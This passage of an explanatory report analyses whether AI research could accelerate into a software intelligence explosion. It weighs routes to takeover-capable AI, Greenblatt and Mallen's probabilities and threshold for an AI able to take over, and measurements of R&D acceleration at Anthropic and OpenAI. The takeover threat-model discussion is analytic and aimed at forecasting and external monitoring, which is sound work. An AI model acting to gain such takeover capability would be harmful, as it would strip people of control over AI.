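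The order of these events would affect how much warning the rest of the world gets. If a company such as OpenAI had to sell its AI's labour to chip manufacturers and their suppliers first, everyone could see that AI was transforming the economy. New factories would take time to build, which would slow the race. The companies and governments that controlled essential equipment would also gain influence. Greenblatt and Mallen give the example of the Netherlands, where ASML makes chipmaking machines.

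A software explosion is one way for developers to reach dangerous AI without this detour, but Greenblatt and Mallen describe several others.

- AI may already be improving fast enough when it nears the dangerous level, with no help from automation.
- A developer could buy many more chips from existing factories. When Greenblatt and Mallen wrote, AI accounted for only about 15% of production on the most advanced lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer, so there was room for several doublings.
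- A major algorithmic discovery could open up a new set of easy improvements.
- Automation could produce a single jump in the speed of research that carries AI past the threshold before progress slows.
- If competitors are weak, a leading developer could get there at a slower pace.

An SIE might also be too slow or too uncompetitive to produce such AI unless the company expanded its hardware as well.

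Greenblatt and Mallen estimate about a 75% chance that this outcome is feasible if AI surpasses top human experts before 2040. They estimate about a 60% chance that it happens in practice. The figures are fairly close because expanding chip production is slow and difficult, so a developer that could do without it probably would. Both are personal judgements that they expected they might revise after thinking more about what a takeover would require.

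Greenblatt gives a probability of roughly 50% that a software explosion is feasible, meaning one that raises effective compute more than 500-fold above the existing trend, or about five years of algorithmic progress. The 75% is higher because it also covers all the other routes. Greenblatt's figure is close to the 49% of Tadepalli's simulations that have an SIE, although Tadepalli does not present his figure as a probability. Greenblatt's estimate depends on how much recent software progress came from extra labour and how much from extra hardware, an uncertainty that also limits other historical estimates of r.

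Hardware, spending and algorithms have grown together throughout the history of AI, and hardware has always grown the slowest. One reader was therefore surprised by both numbers, and saw no reason for algorithms to start growing faster than the other inputs just as AI became dangerous. Past growth is strong evidence against a sudden change while people do the research, but weak evidence about what happens once the supply of research labour depends on the software itself.

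The question about outcomes also has problems. Greenblatt and Mallen call an AI takeover-capable if it would have more than a 25% chance of taking over, assuming nobody else had powerful AI. Another reader pointed out that even present systems might qualify, because a company or country with a guaranteed monopoly on AI could keep developing it until nobody could resist. Greenblatt replied by suggesting a different threshold, the point at which plausible action by human institutions within a few months could no longer prevent a takeover. This threshold is closer to what governments need to know, but it depends on how well they would respond as well as on the AI.

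## Checking the forecast against measurements at AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI contributes to their research. If a software intelligence explosion were under way, software progress would keep accelerating even after accounting for extra chips and staff. A high level of automation is weaker evidence, because AI can take over most of the work without making progress accelerate.

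Suppose a company with fixed staff and chips takes 100 days to produce each software improvement, spending 30 on labour and 70 waiting for experiments. Suppose also that when AI takes over a task, it works ten times as fast as a person. If β is 0.4, each doubling of software efficiency needs 32% more improvements than the previous one.

| Doubling | AI's share of the labour | Days per improvement | Length of the doubling (months) |
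|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 99.7 | 6.0 |
| Second | 26% | 93.0 | 7.4 |
| Third | 60% | 83.8 | 8.8 |
| Fourth | 90% | 75.7 | 10.5 |

Each doubling takes longer than the one before, even as AI's share of the work rises from 1% to 90%. Automation does help, since the fourth doubling would take 13.8 months without it, but even infinitely fast AI would need at least 70 days to complete an improvement.

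An observer also needs at least three measurements of the pace, because comparing this year's with last year's can reveal a speed-up but can't show whether the pace is still rising.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed employees, and saw data on training, compute and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

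The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, its models' scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), on the website Bot Mutiny, reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

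The result also depends on models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic earlier reported a speed-up of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. A few points at the end of a short series can change its slope considerably.

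Infobae reports that METR named other weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in general ability. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but found it hard to say by how much.

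### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Comparing this with the forecasting models requires separating the contributions of software and hardware. Suppose each accounted for half of the earlier progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume.

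1. If the earlier pace was 1, software and compute each contributed 0.5.
2. The pace is now 1.9. Compute still contributes 0.5, so software contributes 1.4, or 2.8 times as much as before.
3. AI accounts for 80% of the additional 0.9, which is 0.72. Without it, software would contribute 0.68.
4. AI therefore makes software progress about 2.1 times as fast (1.4/0.68).

The same calculation gives 1.4 if the overall pace has risen only 1.3-fold, and 2.8 if it has tripled. All these figures are well below the eightfold speed-up that Davidson and Houlden expect at full automation, which is unsurprising while people still direct the research. The figures leave out any contribution AI made before October 2025, so if it was already helping, its total effect is larger.

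The comparison gives one rate before October 2025 and one after, so a single jump in pace would look the same as steady acceleration. The Indian Express reports that AI's contribution has been growing, which suggests the pace is rising. But Anthropic has also been adding staff and experiment compute, and nobody has published measurements over time that exclude their effects.

METR saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would be a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

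### Anthropic's own indicators

The 26% share of research work that Anthropic reported for August comes from an index of tasks "led" by its model Claude. Ramez Naam, a futurist who doubts that AI will improve itself explosively, notes that AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the company's research tasks. The same chart shows AI completing no tasks fully autonomously.

If AI did its 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The index cannot be used to show sustained acceleration, because it cannot rise above 100%. It is more useful for estimating how quickly the work that needs humans is shrinking, which is one of the two quantities in Tadepalli's model of gradual automation.

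Anthropic also checks whether AI has doubled the pace of its research. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It had become less confident in that estimate because models were reaching the maximum scores on its most concrete tests.

A private version of the report was less reassuring. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

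Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has probably crossed it already. She bases this on her own reading of the policy and METR's report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes her view. Anthropic has promised to publish its own analysis.

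None of the estimates is precise enough to distinguish a factor of 1.9 from 2.1. The factor also measures only speed, and a company's acceleration could become self-sustaining before the factor reaches 2.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI grouped its internal research tasks by how long they would take a person, then recorded how often its models succeeded with and without help. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. Naam estimates that the models had an 80% success rate on tasks of about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026. Their performance in July was no better than the average for the whole period.

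METR had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could complete three-hour coding tasks at the same success rate. Naam concludes that real research at OpenAI is at least ten times harder for AI than benchmarks suggest, though he acknowledges that the tasks differ.

The figures are good evidence against near-full automation at OpenAI in July. They are weaker evidence about uplift, because a model that needs one correction during a four-hour task may still save a researcher most of that time. Researchers may also give harder tasks to better models, so the success rate could stay flat while the models become more useful.

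Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest 10% of AI users increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day per researcher at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. At $7,000 a day, a year of 250 working days would cost $1.75 million per researcher. This spending is an input to research, and its effect on progress depends on how well AI labour can substitute for experiments and human judgement.

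### What researchers say about their own productivity

Employees report much larger gains than METR estimates for the company's overall pace. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the answers very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and one person's gain does not translate directly into faster progress for the company. In May, METR (2026) had raised similar objections to a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including objections to its sample size and question framing.

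Anthropic reported a productivity gain of about 4 times from Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead work four hours for every hour that passed, including in meetings. The article considers a gain that large very unlikely.

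The high self-reports and METR's lower estimate could both be right. With Davidson and Houlden's central values, 12 times as much labour would make software progress 2.1 times as fast if it acted like extra researchers working in parallel, or 3.5 times as fast if it acted like researchers who thought faster. A large gain in labour could therefore produce roughly the speed-up that METR's figures imply, though this agreement doesn't show that the 12-fold figure is accurate.

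A survey of technical workers by METR (2026) found smaller gains. The median respondent thought that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by a factor of 3. METR expects the speed figure to overstate the gain in value. On one consistently worded question, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

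Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions but has other problems. Anthropic engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) found that if each line is as good and as concise as before, the increase implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output in every standard economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree, and AI-written code may well be longer than human code that does the same job.

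### Estimating the strength of the loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) uses measurements like these to test whether the acceleration of AI progress could already be self-sustaining, meaning that AI could keep it going without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

Their model is a chain of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product of three of them is above 1:

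(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1

The product is the ratio r, measured while people still do part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it as follows.

1. They assume that software efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year, so dividing one growth rate by the other gives a return to research of 1.
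2. Capability rises by about 6.5 points on Epoch's index when effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). They assume that better software has the same effect as more compute, and define capability so that this elasticity is 6.5.
3. For the product to reach 1, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%.
4. The productivity gains that AI engineers report suggest a rise of around 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

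The loop therefore has a strength of about 0.6 (0.09 × 6.5), which is not enough to sustain acceleration. But Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the effect of each point has been increasing, so they do not rule out that the loop will cross the threshold soon. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calculation very loose and a first draft.

Even a loop this weak can speed up research considerably. Suppose outside inputs alone would sustain software growth at a rate x, and AI adds 0.6 times the total growth rate. The total is then x/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 times x, in the long run. A loop with a strength of 0.5 would double the growth rate, so the doubling at Anthropic is compatible with a loop below the threshold. At a strength of 0.8, the growth rate would be five times x, so progress could become very fast before it became self-sustaining.

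The conclusion depends heavily on the first step. The paper's survey of the evidence includes an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year when all sources of improvement are counted. If research input still triples each year, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, so the estimated 9% would exceed it.

Adjusting for AI labour has the opposite effect. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, and Cunningham and colleagues did not count such growth as research input. Even with a weight of 5%, including AI labour would lower the return to research to about 0.7 and raise the threshold to 21%. But the division assumes steady growth, and a sudden 100-fold increase violates that assumption, so the adjusted figure is no more reliable than the original.

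### Why a measured acceleration might not last

Cunningham and colleagues describe how an acceleration could stop after a short spurt. Suppose a company's computing costs are split equally between two necessary processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45%, and even making it infinitely efficient cuts the total by only 50%. Progress then slows to the speed at which people can improve the other process. An acceleration could also stop because little improvement remains possible. If a piece of software already uses a chip at half its maximum speed, AI research can at most double the software's speed on that chip.

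AI might also improve quickly at the narrow skills that speed up research, such as optimising code, without improving as much at other work. Because the feedback loop needs only those skills, software efficiency could accelerate without broad superintelligence. An index built from easily checked tasks might not show whether AI had improved narrowly or broadly.

### Whether the loop must be five to ten times stronger

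Naam claims the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' main figures imply it would have to be only 1.7 times stronger (15/9).

Another method in their paper can reproduce Naam's range. It measures an input's effect on research effort by that input's share of research spending. The effect of one index point is then the share spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor for how much a more capable model is worth compared with extra copies. The paper puts this factor at 0.15 to 0.3. If running AI researchers takes 10% of research spending, each point raises research effort by 1.5% to 3%, which is one-tenth to one-fifth of the required 15%.

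METR's survey of technical workers gives similar numbers. In the survey, the value of work rose from 1.3 to 2 times over a year while the index rose about 15 points, or roughly 3% per point. The forecast rise from 2 to 2.5 times works out to 1.5% per point.

The inputs are weak in both cases. No company publishes the share of its research spending that goes on AI labour, and OpenAI's figures suggest it is rising quickly. If the share were 30% instead of 10%, the shortfall would be 1.7-fold to 3.4-fold. The factor of 0.15 to 0.3 comes from dividing the results of two studies that used different tasks and older models. With a factor of 0.15, the method would rule out a self-sustaining loop even if the whole budget went on AI labour. The survey covered technical workers in general, who may gain less from AI than researchers at AI companies.

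METR's assessment of Anthropic allows a check that does not rely on self-reports.

1. If AI has made software progress 2.1 times as fast, and λ is 0.6, effective research effort has risen 3.3-fold.
2. At the old pace of about 15 points a year, this is 8% per point. At 1.9 times that pace, it is 4%.
3. The shortfall is therefore between about two and four times.

This estimate is as uncertain as METR's, and it would be larger if returns to extra effort diminished less. Naam's range looks too pessimistic for a leading AI company in late 2026, but he is probably right that the loop was still below the threshold. That may not hold if software progress was near tenfold a year, which would halve each of these shortfalls.

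### The case that acceleration is close

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, agree that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold. They think newer systems are likely approaching it, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

Their own calculation covers progress after full automation. They take central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research, and average the underlying exponents to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months, so a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks.

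A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers increases research output by a factor of 2.6. That is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work, and Jones's model has λ at 1 or below. With the same r, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17 if λ were 1, and about three years if it were Davidson and Houlden's 0.6. Chan and colleagues' calculation also leaves out limits on compute and data.

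Patel argues that automation will come much earlier. Until recently he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's main evidence is mathematics. AI struggled with high-school competition problems in 2024 and, by his account, solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026. Toby Ord has pointed out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does. Companies want methods that make training more efficient, even if nobody understands why they work, and researchers can often find such methods by persistently combining existing ideas.

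The analogy is good evidence for rapid gains on well-defined research problems, but weaker evidence where checking an answer takes a lot of compute. Verifying a formal proof takes little, while showing that a training method works at the scale of a leading model may need a large share of a company's chips. Patel's argument is therefore mostly evidence about when automation will arrive, and much less about whether fixed hardware would slow progress afterwards.

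Direct tests of AI on research work have had mixed results. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that came up with its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though they note that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. They also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

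### Which measurements inform which parameters

| Measurement | What it helps to estimate | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research that AI leads or completes alone | How quickly human-only work is shrinking | The importance of the tasks that remain |
| Uplift reported by researchers, or code output | Gain in research labour; with a capability index, the feedback exponent (m) | Trials that measure output, and the weight of labour relative to compute |
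| Growth of a capability index, minus the effect of training compute | Current speed of software progress | Training compute of recent models |
| The same growth over several periods, minus the effects of staff and experiment compute | Whether progress is accelerating | Regular data on staff and compute |
| Division of research spending between people, experiments and AI labour | Growth of research input, and so returns to research (r) | Several years of spending data |
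| Scores on tests of experimental design | How fast research taste improves | Results on problems without automatic scoring |

AI companies hold almost all the missing data. Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson, want governments and independent auditors to receive standard reports. To detect the start of an intelligence explosion, they would monitor both the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. If only the AI share rises, this could be the case in this section's opening table where AI does 90% of the labour and progress slows down.

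Cunningham and colleagues also suggest an easy way to learn how far compute limits research. Companies could ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. The answers would be guesses, but from people who decide every week whether a project needs another researcher or more chips.
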